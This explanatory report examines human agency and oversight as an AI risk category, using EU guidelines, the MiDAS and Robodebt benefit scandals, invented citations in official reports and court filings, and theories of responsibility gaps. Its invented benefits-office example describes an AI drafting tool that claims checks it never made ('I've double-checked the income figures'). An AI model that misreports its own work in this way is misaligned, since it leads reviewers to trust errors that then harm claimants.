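# Human agency and oversight as an AI risk category: unclear accountability, simulated human traits, unchecked errors and untrained users

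## What is the "human agency and oversight" category, and why are these four risks grouped together?

"Human agency and oversight" is a category of artificial intelligence (AI) risk that concerns the people around a system more than the software itself. The name comes from ethics guidelines that an expert group wrote for the European Commission in 2019. In this report, the category covers four failures: nobody can tell who wrote an output or who is responsible for it; a system behaves like a person, and people trust it like one; nobody catches the system's mistakes; or the person operating it lacks the skill to judge its output. A more accurate model would make fewer mistakes, but it would not settle who is responsible for the rest, and its users would get less practice in spotting them.

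### Agency and oversight are different things

Human agency is a person's ability to form their own judgement and act on it, knowing what is influencing them. Human oversight means the arrangements by which people monitor an AI system and can correct, override or stop it. An organisation has to set up and pay for these arrangements.

Human agency and oversight can fail separately. Suppose the maker of a companion chatbot watches it closely, logs every fault and can switch it off within a minute. Oversight is good, but a lonely user may still come to believe that the chatbot cares about him and arrange his life around that belief. If a warehouse sorting machine has a broken stop button, oversight has failed, but nobody's judgement has suffered.

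Oversight is best understood as one way to protect agency. Others include telling people that they are dealing with a machine, or leaving AI out of a decision altogether. Oversight also depends on agency, because a supervisor who cannot form an independent view of an output cannot really supervise it. The person overseeing the AI is often not the person whose agency needs protecting. For example, a bank clerk may review an AI recommendation to refuse a loan, but the decision affects the applicant.

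### The 2019 Guidelines and the 2020 assessment list

The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) lists human agency and oversight first among seven requirements for trustworthy AI. The others are technical robustness and safety, privacy, transparency, fairness, societal and environmental well-being, and accountability. According to the Commission, its independent High-Level Expert Group on AI, set up in June 2018, released a draft of the guidelines that December, received more than 500 comments, and presented the final text on 8 April 2019.

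The Guidelines also contained a checklist, which the Commission piloted in the second half of 2019 with two public questionnaires and fifty in-depth interviews at selected companies. In July 2020 the High-Level Expert Group on AI published the final version, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*. Organisations fill it in themselves, and the group's members state that they do not guarantee that a system assessed with it meets the seven requirements. ALTAI is a careful list of what might go wrong, but it is not evidence that these problems happen often or that answering the questions prevents them.

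The wording changed slightly between the two documents. In the 2019 text, which PANELFIT's *Human agency and oversight* reproduces, AI systems should support the user's agency, foster fundamental rights and "allow for human oversight". In the 2020 text, oversight underpins those rights. This is a stronger claim, because a system could "allow for" oversight that nobody exercises.

ALTAI covers agency and oversight in separate subsections, with six main questions on agency and five on oversight. The four risks are a way of interpreting these questions, not headings in ALTAI itself. They match some of the questions closely and others only loosely.

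| Failure | Questions under "human agency and oversight" | Related questions elsewhere in the list |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear authorship and accountability | Could people be unsure whether a decision, content or advice comes from an algorithm? | Accountability (requirement 7); traceability, under transparency (4) |
| Simulated human traits | Could people be unsure whether they are dealing with a human? Does the system simulate social interaction, or risk creating attachment? | Social relationships and attachment, under societal well-being (6) |
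| Unchecked errors | Could users over-rely on the system? Do mechanisms exist to detect adverse effects and respond to them? Is there a safe way to stop? | Accuracy and fallback plans, under technical robustness (2) |
| Untrained users | Have the people overseeing the system had specific training in how to do it? | Training material for users (4); loss of workers' skills (6); risk training (7) |

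Of the four risks, unclear accountability fits the category least well. The agency questions concern confusion about where an output came from, but a person can know that an algorithm refused her claim and still find nobody who will answer for the refusal. The High-Level Expert Group on AI covered accountability in requirement 7, which deals with responsibility for developing, deploying and using a system, along with audits and redress for people it harms. Attachment to AI appears both as a question under agency and as a concern under societal well-being. The training question is narrower than the risk of untrained users because it concerns only the people who oversee a system. The group addresses ordinary users under transparency, where it asks whether they have received suitable training material and disclaimers.

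Grouping these four risks is a choice, and there are arguments against it. Emotional attachment to a chatbot and a wrong figure in an official letter are very different harms that call for different experts, and accountability has its own body of law and philosophy. The case for keeping the four together depends on whether they make one another worse. If a reviewer misses errors partly because the system sounds like a colleague, and partly because nobody taught her what its errors look like, then fixing only the review procedure will solve only part of the problem.

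### Loops, command, providers and deployers

The Guidelines and ALTAI both name three forms of oversight, which recur throughout the literature.

- **Human-in-the-loop:** a person can intervene in every decision the system makes. A radiologist who must confirm each scan that an AI system flags is in the loop.
- **Human-on-the-loop:** a person takes part in the design and monitors operation, but does not review each decision. An engineer who helped to set the system's thresholds and watches its weekly error figures is on the loop.
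- **Human-in-command:** people oversee the system's whole activity, including its economic, social and legal effects, and decide when, how and whether to use it. A hospital board that can withdraw the tool from the emergency department is in command.

An organisation can use several of these forms of oversight at once, and the hospital just described uses all of them. The High-Level Expert Group on AI says in its glossary that human-in-the-loop oversight, which allows intervention in every decision, is in many cases "neither possible nor desirable". For example, nobody could review every message that an email filter sorts, and few people would want their mail read. The group proposed that, other things being equal, the less oversight people can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs.

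All three definitions describe a power to step in, but none requires anyone to notice when stepping in is necessary. An organisation can therefore truthfully report a human in the loop and still have very little oversight. For example, a reviewer with full authority to reject a faulty output may approve it because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion and discount evidence against it.

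A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is an organisation or professional that uses the system under its own authority. For example, a software company that sells a scan-reading tool is a provider, and the hospital that buys and uses it is a deployer. The EU's AI Act gives them different duties. For individuals, ALTAI distinguishes the end-user, who operates the system, from the subject, who is affected by its output.

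### How the MIT repository divides the same ground

Other classification schemes group AI risks differently. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) gathered 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks into a public database at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and sorted them into seven domains and 24 subdomains. They did so partly because people in the field use one word for different problems and different words for the same problem. For example, "privacy" can mean that a model does not leak its training data, or that a government does not watch its citizens.

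Human–computer interaction, one of the seven domains, has two subdomains. Subdomain 5.1, "overreliance and unsafe use", covers people who anthropomorphise an AI system (attribute human thoughts, feelings or intentions to it), trust it or rely on it. The harms include emotional or material dependence, weaker social ties, and injury when someone uses AI inappropriately in a critical situation such as a medical emergency. Subdomain 5.2, "loss of human agency and autonomy", covers people who delegate key decisions to AI, and systems whose decisions reduce human control. People may feel disempowered, lose the ability to shape their own lives, or lose mental ability from lack of use.

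This classification divides the subject differently from the European category. The expert group separated what happens to a person from what an organisation does about it. Slattery and colleagues classified risks, and oversight inside an organisation is a safeguard, so it has no subdomain. Their "governance failure" subdomain mentions weak oversight, but mainly in the sense of regulation that lags behind the technology. The four failures therefore fall in different parts of the classification. Simulated human traits belong in 5.1, and false output belongs under misinformation. Difficulty holding anyone accountable and the inability to find and correct errors both fall under "lack of transparency or interpretability" in the definitions that accompany the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The untrained user has no entry, though the phrase "unsafe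 use" in 5.1 comes closest.

Both schemes are valid. A regulator who wants to know what harms to expect may prefer the MIT version, while a manager who has to assign tasks will probably get more from the European one. But figures for "overreliance" in one document and "human oversight failures" in another may measure quite different things.

Slattery and colleagues also sorted the risks by cause, labelling each as caused by a human, an AI system, or something "other". They labelled 21% of the coded risks "other", either because the source was vague or because the harm arose from people and AI systems interacting. They acknowledge that many risks involve such interaction, although existing frameworks rarely theorise about how it works. This difficulty in assigning a cause bears directly on the four failures. With an unchecked error, for example, the software produces the wrong figure, but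 the harm also requires a person to let it through.

### Where experts rank these risks

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about the 24 subdomains. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the spread of the group's answers and the reasons behind them, and may then revise their own. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantive research contributions.

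The experts rated only the risks they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, that it might cause in the five years to 2030. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They did this twice, first assuming that organisations and governments carry on as they are, then assuming pragmatic, cost-effective countermeasures. In a separate question, every expert saw all 24 risks and chose up to three that worried them most.

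Overreliance and unsafe use ranked 20th of 24 by severity but 8th among top concerns. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside an expert's own field may be more salient to them, or that experts care about things the severity scale does not fully capture. The second explanation is plausible because the scale covered ten areas of harm, including physical injury, financial loss, privacy and democratic norms, but not lost skill, emotional dependence or weakened judgement. An expert who feared that people would stop thinking for themselves had to express this as damage to civil rights or democracy, or leave it out. However, the survey results cannot show which explanation is right, because only people with relevant expertise rated severity, while everyone voted on top concerns.

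Even with pragmatic countermeasures, the experts on average gave every one of the 24 risks, including the one ranked twentieth, at least a 5% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. Those probabilities deserve caution because the participants were specialists in AI risk with no established record as forecasters, some had put themselves forward, and 79% came from Europe or North America. Saeri and colleagues cite research in which domain experts gave extreme outcomes much higher odds than proven forecasters did. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the work and reviewed its design, though the team states that the bank had no influence on the data or their analysis. All five members of the core team had also co-written the MIT repository, so the study uses the division into 5.1 and 5.2 without testing it.

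The results on responsibility are more informative about this category than the ranking. On a five-point scale, the experts rated the vulnerability of AI users and of people affected by AI at 4 or 5 for nearly every risk. For most risks, they rated the responsibility of affected people at only 2 or 3, and that of governance bodies and developers of general-purpose models at 4 or 5. The experts disagreed more in their written comments on overreliance and lost agency. One blamed deployers, who have reasons to ignore methods that would reduce overreliance. (The study's "deployer" is broader than the European term, since it includes a company that builds AI into a product for the public.) Another held the user primarily responsible and hoped that AI literacy, the skills and knowledge needed to use a system in an informed way and recognise its risks, would help. A third raised the developers'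 score to the maximum because their design choices come before everyone else's. Saeri and colleagues regard disagreement about responsibility as largely a dispute over values, which more data would not resolve.

One expert on the panel wrote that generative AI tools are nearly accurate, so users gradually lose their suspicion, even though the tools can still make very large errors.

### An invented example: the benefits office

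Suppose a town's benefits office buys an AI drafting tool. The tool reads a claimant's file and proposes a decision letter. A caseworker has to click "approve" before the letter goes out, so every decision nominally has a human in the loop. The software company is the provider, the office is the deployer, the caseworkers are end-users, and the claimants are subjects.

The letters carry the office's letterhead but no one's name. Nobody records which sentences the software wrote or whether the caseworker changed any. Since no individual has to answer for the wording, nobody objects when the tool writes in the first person, as in "I have gone through your bank statements." A caseworker who had to sign the letter would delete that sentence, because she has not gone through the statements.

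Caseworkers see messages in the same voice above each draft, such as "I've double-checked the income figures." The message is only generated text and no second check has taken place, but it reads like an assurance from a careful colleague. After a few weeks of good drafts, most of the staff stop redoing the sums. Then a claim arrives from a man who earns €900 a month and received a single back payment of €1,200 in March. The limit is €1,500 a month, but the tool counts the back payment as regular income, calculates a total of €2,100 and drafts a refusal. The caseworker approves it without spending the two minutes with a calculator and the rulebook that would have exposed the mistake.

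Nobody found the error, so nobody logged it. At the end of the year, the manager sees few corrections across several thousand letters and concludes that the tool rarely makes mistakes. She cancels the two-day course on calculating entitlements because it now seems like an unnecessary expense. The next caseworkers to join have never worked out a claim by hand, so they could not spot a miscounted back payment.

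The man appeals and asks who decided his case. The new caseworker cannot explain how the office treats one-off payments. The office blames the software, and the software company blames the employee who clicked "approve", who has since moved to another department.

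## What has gone wrong in practice?

Two real benefits systems, one in Michigan and one in Australia, failed in much the same way as the invented benefits office, but with even less checking. Neither needed a caseworker's approval before a demand for money went out. Both were largely rule-based, meaning the software applied fixed instructions written by people and, unlike most current AI, did not learn from data. Both cases are in the past, but courts, state agencies and a public inquiry have examined them closely enough to trace the errors from the first calculation to the final payout. The more recent cases involve generative AI, which produces new text, and its tendency to invent sources.

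### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) around 2012 to detect benefit fraud. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described how the system worked in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute*, taking its facts from the claimants' complaint. Those facts are therefore allegations, although the state later acknowledged some of the main ones.

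1. MiDAS compared the wages that employers reported with what claimants had reported. Claimants reported their income week by week, but MiDAS took the total for a quarter and spread it evenly over every week.
2. If the two did not match, MiDAS sent the claimant an online questionnaire, with ten days to reply. One question asked whether the claimant had intentionally given false information. The notice did not explain the reason for the suspicion.
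3. If the claimant chose certain answers, or did not reply, the system recorded fraud by default.
4. The agency demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of four times that amount. It could take the money from tax refunds and wages.

In another order in the same case, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan said the automated decision was based on "logic trees", or chains of if-then rules.

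The fault was in the first step, where MiDAS spread a person's wages evenly across the quarter. Suppose a woman earns $1,000 a week for the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other seven, correctly reporting no wages for them. MiDAS would divide her $6,000 by 13 and treat her as having earned about $462 every week, so it would look as if she had misreported her wages.

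Only the claimant could catch this mistake, and she might never hear about it. MiDAS reviewed claims going back six years, so it sent questionnaires to people who had long since stopped claiming and no longer checked their online accounts. Some letters went to old addresses. Claimants had 30 days to appeal after the formal notice, and many found out only after the deadline had passed. According to the complaint, the state's auditor found that the agency left well over 90% of calls about appeals unanswered. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* reports that the state later acknowledged it had failed to have a person double-check the computer's conclusions.

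The agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015, after almost two years. Local journalists did much to expose the problem. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reported that a television station had been covering false accusations for a year by the time the state's Auditor General published a critical report in April 2016. That December, Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the state had re-examined some of the cases and found the system wrong in 93% of those.

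A fuller review followed in 2017. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency, in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), gave results for 62,784 cases in which people had received a fraud penalty and not appealed:

| How the agency originally decided the case | Cases | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

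The software passed only some cases to investigators, and those may have differed from the rest to begin with, so the difference does not show that investigators halved the error rate. Partway through the review, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reported on 14,454 cases that had involved some work by staff (*Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, 2017). In 72% of the reversals, the original finding rested on wages averaged over a quarter. Involving staff did little good where they accepted this faulty calculation.

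Some claimants still owed money after a reversal. According to the Talent Investment Agency, most had received money to which they were not entitled but had not intended to commit fraud. This is the state's own account of its mistakes and may be generous. Even if it is right, intent greatly affected how much a claimant owed. An honest claimant with a $2,000 overpayment would owe $2,000, whereas a fraud finding would add a penalty of $8,000.

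The claimants suffered most of the harm. One plaintiff said that she lost her home after the agency refused her new claim because of a fraud finding she had never heard about. Another filed for bankruptcy. The state set out to refund more than $20.8 million and later agreed to a separate $20 million settlement. The court gave final approval on 29 January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024), more than eight years after the automatic findings stopped. About 3,000 people were to share the money, according to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (2024).

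It proved harder to hold any individual or company responsible. Claimants sued three companies that had helped to build or manage the fraud-detection system. The companies argued that the case could not go ahead without the state, which is immune from such claims for damages, but the district court rejected that argument. In 2023 the appeals court ruled for two agency supervisors in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute*. Sutton, writing for the court, held that the four remaining claimants had not shown a breach of clearly established law.

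### Australia's Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government ran a scheme, which became known as Robodebt, to recover overpaid welfare benefits. It averaged income data from the tax office to work out what people should have received each fortnight, so it produced false debts for people who worked irregular hours.

Before Robodebt, a compliance officer handled every investigation by hand. The Commonwealth Ombudsman pointed out in *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration* (2017) that when the government automated the process, the calculation stayed the same but the information going into it changed. A test of the software's arithmetic would therefore have missed the problem.

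A royal commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, reported on the scheme in July 2023. It described the automation as "a system of business rules" that could not depart from its set actions, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) reports that the commission also found "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating debts and notifying people during the scheme's online phase. As in Michigan, the people accused had to find the error themselves.

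Robodebt was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept it going until November 2019, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, Australia's financial regulator. During that time, a tribunal that hears appeals against government decisions repeatedly rejected income averaging, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Each ruling could help the person who had appealed, but the scheme kept sending demands to other people.

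People had already reported Robodebt's errors and those in charge did not act, so better error detection would not have been enough. In the European guidelines' terms, Robodebt had no human in the loop, and human-in-command oversight also failed. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a way for frontline staff to pass on concerns, a system for bringing important tribunal decisions to senior officials, and publication of the significant ones. It also suggested a body with the power to audit automated decisions. These proposals concern what happens after somebody finds an error, which a rule requiring a person to review each decision would not address.

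Some of the obstruction was deliberate. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC, 2026) investigated six people referred by the royal commission and found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in Robodebt rollout*, published by Information Age, reports that one of them, a general manager in the department that developed the scheme, intentionally misled officials in another department while preparing a Cabinet submission in 2015. The NACC cleared the other four and ruled out referring anyone for criminal charges, according to Michael West Media's *'Grossly disappointing': robodebt victim's despair* (2026). One woman told the outlet that the government had taken A$11,500 from her bank account without warning.

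The government had promoted Robodebt as a way to recover A$1.7 billion. The scheme affected more than 440,000 people, many of them among Australia's poorest. The inquiry found that it had caused at least three known suicides, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims*. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation. According to The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme*, this brought total redress to about A$2.4 billion, including A$1.76 billion in cancelled and refunded debts.

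### Invented sources in official and professional documents

Generative AI has brought a different kind of error into public documents. A chatbot that drafts a report can cite articles that don't exist, with plausible authors, titles and journals. This is a form of hallucination, the usual name for fluent AI output that is false or invented. The MiDAS error was repeated in thousands of files, so a single correction to the formula would have removed it from all of them, whereas a false reference may appear only once, among dozens of real ones.

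The table below covers four cases from 2025 and 2026. Details of the first two come from iAfrica, a news site that surveyed several such incidents. Details of the South African case come from iAfrica and allAfrica, and details of the last case come from The Irish Times' *KPMG the latest firm to be caught out using AI*.

| Document | What was wrong | Who found it | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
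| Report by the consultancy Deloitte for Australia's employment department (2025) | Footnotes and references; academics also alleged invented quotations | Academics, whose concerns appeared in the *Australian Financial Review* | Deloitte corrected the report and refunded part of its fee |
| Two threat reports by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency (2025) | 26 of 492 footnotes in one of the reports | Researchers at a German public university | ENISA admitted the errors |
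| South Africa's draft national AI policy (April 2026) | At least 6 of 67 sources | Journalists | The minister withdrew the draft after 16 days |
| Report by the consultancy KPMG on using AI in business (June 2026) | Case studies about the bank UBS and Britain's National Health Service | GPTZero, a research group | KPMG removed the report from some websites |

The authors, whoever signed off the document and, for the Deloitte report, the client were meant to catch these errors. Outsiders found them instead, after publication. This pattern partly reflects which errors become public, since a false footnote that a Deloitte manager deletes before a report goes out won't make the news. The four cases show that internal checks can fail, but not how often they do.

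South Africa's minister said that AI-generated citations had most likely gone into the policy "without proper verification". At two minutes per reference, one person would have needed about two and a quarter hours to check whether all 67 sources existed, and about two working days to do the same for the 492 footnotes in the ENISA report. Confirming that a real source supports the claim attached to it takes much longer, but checking whether the sources existed would have caught several of these errors. In South Africa, some of the cited journals did not exist, and others were real but had never published the cited article.

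A quick spot check can easily miss these errors. If exactly six of South Africa's 67 sources were false, someone who looked up five at random would have had a 62% chance of finding none of them. With ten lookups, the chance would still have been 36%. For the ENISA report, ten lookups would have had a 58% chance of missing all 26 errors.

Correcting a document does not reveal how far the error spread. The South African minister promised consequences for those responsible for drafting and quality assurance. But Nomalanga Mashinini, a cyber law lecturer at the University of the Witwatersrand, complained on allAfrica that the department had not disclosed which AI tool its staff used, who used it, at what stage, or which parts of the policy relied on the false sources. Without this information, outsiders cannot tell whether someone added a few inessential references to a finished policy or based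 an argument on research that did not exist. Some respected scholars also found themselves credited with work they had not written.

In May 2025, the Trump administration published a report on children's health that cited studies that did not exist. Some of its web addresses contained text that often indicates the use of ChatGPT. According to iAfrica, the White House press secretary called the errors "formatting issues", and a revised version appeared within hours. The correction would have helped later readers, but it did not explain how the invented studies got into the report.

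The KPMG case is a little different because it involved invented events at real organisations. UBS could have said at once whether the description of its work was accurate. The Irish Times points out that companies use reports by large consultancies to justify their decisions. A manager who adopts an AI tool partly because UBS supposedly benefited from a similar one may never learn that KPMG has withdrawn the example.

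Deloitte had similar trouble in Canada, where its 526-page healthcare report for the government of Newfoundland and Labrador contained false citations. iAfrica reports that the Canadian government now requires bidders to disclose every intended use of AI. Disclosure would help officials identify which documents need closer attention, but someone still has to check the references.

### Court filings with invented cases

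Lawyers have made the same mistake in court, where their opponents have a strong reason to look for it. The best-known early example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case in which a passenger sued an airline over an injury. His lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The airline's lawyers could not find the decisions, and in 2023 the judge fined the passenger's lawyers.

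The case received worldwide publicity, but the practice continued. Mashinini notes that lawyers in several countries, including South Africa, have cited sources that do not exist. The safeguard also weakens if both sides rely on the same kind of tool. The Irish Times reported that a Mississippi judge had to pause a case in June 2026 after it emerged that lawyers on both sides had used AI to prepare their filings.

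A false citation in court can harm the client as well as the lawyer, because an argument fails if the cases supporting it do not exist. The other side also has to pay someone to search for the invented cases. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with such filings. It misses any invented case that neither the judge nor the other side looked up.

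### When a reviewer was present

The cases so far mostly involve missing checks. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) also covers failures in which people did review the output. Hoffmann works at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). She used reports from the AI Incident Database, a non-profit collection of harms and near misses, to identify six ways AI causes harm. Three are intentional: systems designed to do harm, misuse of ordinary systems, and attacks on AI systems. The other three are unintentional.

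- **AI failure:** the system makes an error, malfunctions or produces biased output.
- **Failure of human oversight:** a person working with the system does not notice a problem, or does not overrule the system when they should.
- **Integration harm:** a system works as intended but causes harm in the setting where someone has put it to use, such as a scheduling tool that gives shop workers unpredictable hours.

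Hoffmann gives an example of failed oversight from an English test that some immigrants to the United Kingdom took to prove their language skills. ETS, which ran the test, used voice recognition to find people who had sat it for somebody else. If the software flagged a recording, two members of staff had to agree before ETS could declare the result invalid, which in principle was a stronger safeguard than a single reviewer.

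Over three years, the software flagged 97% of the recordings. The staff declared more than half of the flagged results invalid and the rest questionable. The British government then cancelled thousands of visas and began deportations.

Hoffmann suggests that automation bias and anchoring (staying close to an initial suggestion) influenced the reviewers, although she could not establish what training they had. A reviewer looking at one recording at a time might have seen nothing odd about the latest flag. But a weekly count should have made somebody suspicious of the software, because the flags, if correct, meant that almost everyone taking the test had cheated. It appears that nobody checked. The remedy would have been on-the-loop monitoring of the totals, in addition to the two people already reviewing each case.

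Reviewers may also have good reasons not to overrule a system. NarxCare, a tool used in the United States, scores patients on their risk of misusing opioids. Its maker says the score should only inform a doctor's decision. But many states require doctors to consult the program before prescribing controlled drugs, and in some, police can see the data without a warrant. According to Hoffmann, doctors who fear losing their licences rely heavily on the scores, and some patients with severe pain have had difficulty getting medication they need. Training these doctors to spot errors would not remove the risk they take by disagreeing with the score.

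Another of her examples, which she classes as an AI failure, is an algorithm that Arkansas used to decide how many hours of home care disabled people should receive. Some recipients lost many hours even though their health had not changed. Despite their complaints, neither the state agency nor the software supplier found the fault until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the program. The program had handled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy incorrectly, and the errors affected more than 19% of the people in the scheme. As in Michigan and Australia, the people harmed by the error had to do most of the work of exposing it.

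### How common are such failures?

The AI Incident Database had collected more than 1,200 incidents between November 2020 and October 2025, when Hoffmann's study was published, including 279 added in 2025. Hoffmann classified a random sample of 200, allowing more than one mechanism per incident, and found that AI failures had contributed to 89. In many of the cases she describes, a system's error caused harm because nobody stopped it, so "AI failure" and "failure of human oversight" overlap considerably.

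The AI Incident Database also uses an automated classifier to sort incidents by the MIT risk categories. A 2026 version of its figures covers 988 incidents, of which 105 (11%) involve false or misleading information, the category where invented references would naturally fall. The five largest of the seven MIT domains account for 948 incidents. If each incident has a single domain, as the totals suggest, at most 40 fall under the other two, human–computer interaction and socioeconomic harm. Overreliance and loss of human agency, the two human–computer interaction risks, therefore make up at most about 4% of the count.

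Harms that rarely appear in the database may still be common. When someone becomes emotionally dependent on a chatbot, or a student gradually loses the ability to write, there is no obvious event for a journalist to report. Hoffmann says that the effects of AI companions on relationships, and of overreliance on AI in education, seldom appear as individual incidents. The database is better suited to wrongful arrests and fake citations, which involve an identifiable victim or document.

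The database also gives each incident one main cause, attributing 699 to AI, 281 to humans and eight to something else. A case like the Deloitte report, where software made an error and people let it through, could reasonably be attributed to either AI or humans.

The totals cannot give a rate of failure, mainly because there is no reliable count of how many times people used AI without incident. The database also depends on press coverage, so it over-represents striking events and topics already in the news. In addition, one entry can describe harm to a single person or to thousands.

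Trends are hard to read for the same reason. Suppose organisations publish 1,000 reports with AI-generated references, and 50 of these contain an invented source. If outsiders check 100 reports at random, they can expect to find about five bad ones. If they check 200 the following year, they can expect to find about ten, so the number of recorded incidents would double even though the reports are no worse.

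To measure an error rate, someone has to check all the outputs or a random sample of them, including those nobody has complained about. The German researchers found 26 errors in 492 footnotes, but that figure applies to one document. Michigan could calculate how many of its computer-only fraud findings were wrong because its staff reviewed tens of thousands of cases that nobody had appealed.

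## Who is responsible for what an AI system produces?

The state of Michigan eventually paid for the false fraud findings that MiDAS produced, but an appeals court ruled in favour of the two supervisors claimants had sued. Whether anyone was responsible depends on which kind of responsibility is meant.

Causal responsibility means having brought about a harm. The formula that averaged people's wages was causally responsible for the false findings, much as ice on a pavement can be responsible for a fall. Moral responsibility, in the sense most common in this debate, means deserving blame, usually because someone knew or should have known what they were doing and could have acted differently. Legal responsibility, or liability, means that a court can punish someone or make them pay. Liability often follows blame, but an employer may have to pay for an employee's mistake despite doing nothing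 wrong. A duty to give an account means having to explain to the people affected what happened and why. A doctor has this duty to her patient even when her diagnosis is correct.

AI systems can cause harm. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) describes the worry that these systems cannot take on moral or legal responsibility for that harm, and that they will increasingly do things that a person used to be responsible for.

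### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a harm for which no person seems to meet the usual conditions for responsibility. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) gives the best-known argument that learning machines will create such gaps.

1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could choose freely between alternatives. Responsibility therefore needs foresight and control.
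2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has both. The manual tells the operator what the machine will do, so the operator answers for normal use and the manufacturer answers for defects. If a candle burns down a house, the person who lit it is responsible, but if the candle explodes, its maker is.
3. A learning machine changes its own behaviour while it runs. Neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict or control what it will do in a particular situation.
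4. It is therefore unfair to hold either of them responsible for what it does.

Matthias thought that society could not realistically give up such machines, so morality and law would have to deal with the gap. In one of his examples, a lift that learns from the traffic in an office building leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory.

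The third premise is true of particular events but much weaker for kinds of event. Nobody could have predicted that the lift would strand this man on this morning, but a company whose lifts learn by trial and error knows that some passengers will wait too long, and it can add a rule that sends a lift to anyone who has waited five minutes. In a footnote, Matthias dismisses such statistical knowledge because it does not guarantee that the machine will make no errors. That seems too quick, since people can take precautions without a guarantee. According to Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a think-tank paper on liability for AI agents, courts in negligence cases consider whether a reasonable person could have anticipated the type of harm that occurred.

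Matthias concedes in another footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. He treats this as a separate matter, but that responsibility may be enough for the injured party. A similar point applies to his example of a program that looks for lung cancer where no senior pathologist is available. Its designers accept more false alarms so that it will miss fewer cancers. They cannot know which healthy patients will get a frightening result, but they chose that balance and can defend it.

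The first premise has problems too. *Find the Gap* points out that gaps in knowledge and control are routine, and that people would hardly ever be responsible for anything if such gaps excused them. A hospital director cannot foresee every mistake a nurse will make, but she is still responsible for staffing and training.

Matthias also says he will usually treat moral and legal responsibility together, but his conclusion does not automatically apply to law. Under strict liability, which courts have traditionally applied to unusually dangerous activities, a defendant may have to pay even after taking every reasonable precaution. Lawmakers can therefore make someone pay for a harm even when nobody deserves blame for it.

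Even a system that does not learn can leave no one clearly responsible for what it produces. MiDAS followed fixed rules, and anyone could have found its fault by working through an example on paper. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, note that bureaucracies and companies produced responsibility gaps long before AI through what political theorists call the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that each can reasonably hold the others responsible.

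The argument still holds in a narrower case, where a system causes a kind of harm that nobody could have anticipated with reasonable care. This case is more relevant to AI agents, which use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with limited human direction, than to fixed programs. Nannini, Smith and colleagues explain in *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) that agents can build up a memory and adjust their behaviour in response to results. They conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the essential requirements of the EU's AI Act. If they are right, such agents should not be on the market, and Europe has taken the option that Matthias thought unrealistic, at least for the most sensitive uses.

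### Four gaps, and two conditions for control

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that the debate has suffered from treating responsibility as one thing. They divide the gap into four.

| Gap | What goes missing | Their example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame | A car crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their decisions to one another | A doctor who cannot give a patient the reasons for her diagnosis |
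| Public accountability | Public bodies' ability to explain their decisions to citizens | A government that relies on a private company's AI system |
| Active responsibility | The awareness, ability or motivation to prevent harm in future | Engineers or managers who look only at the technical benefits |

This division helps analyze the cases in the previous section. In Robodebt, culpable people could be identified, since the anti-corruption commission found serious corrupt conduct by two of them. But people who received a demand could not get a proper explanation of it, which is a failure of public accountability. A remedy for one gap may do nothing for another. Compensating a claimant does not explain why the agency accused her, and displaying a model's reasons will not help if the engineer who could fix the model thinks safety is somebody else's job.

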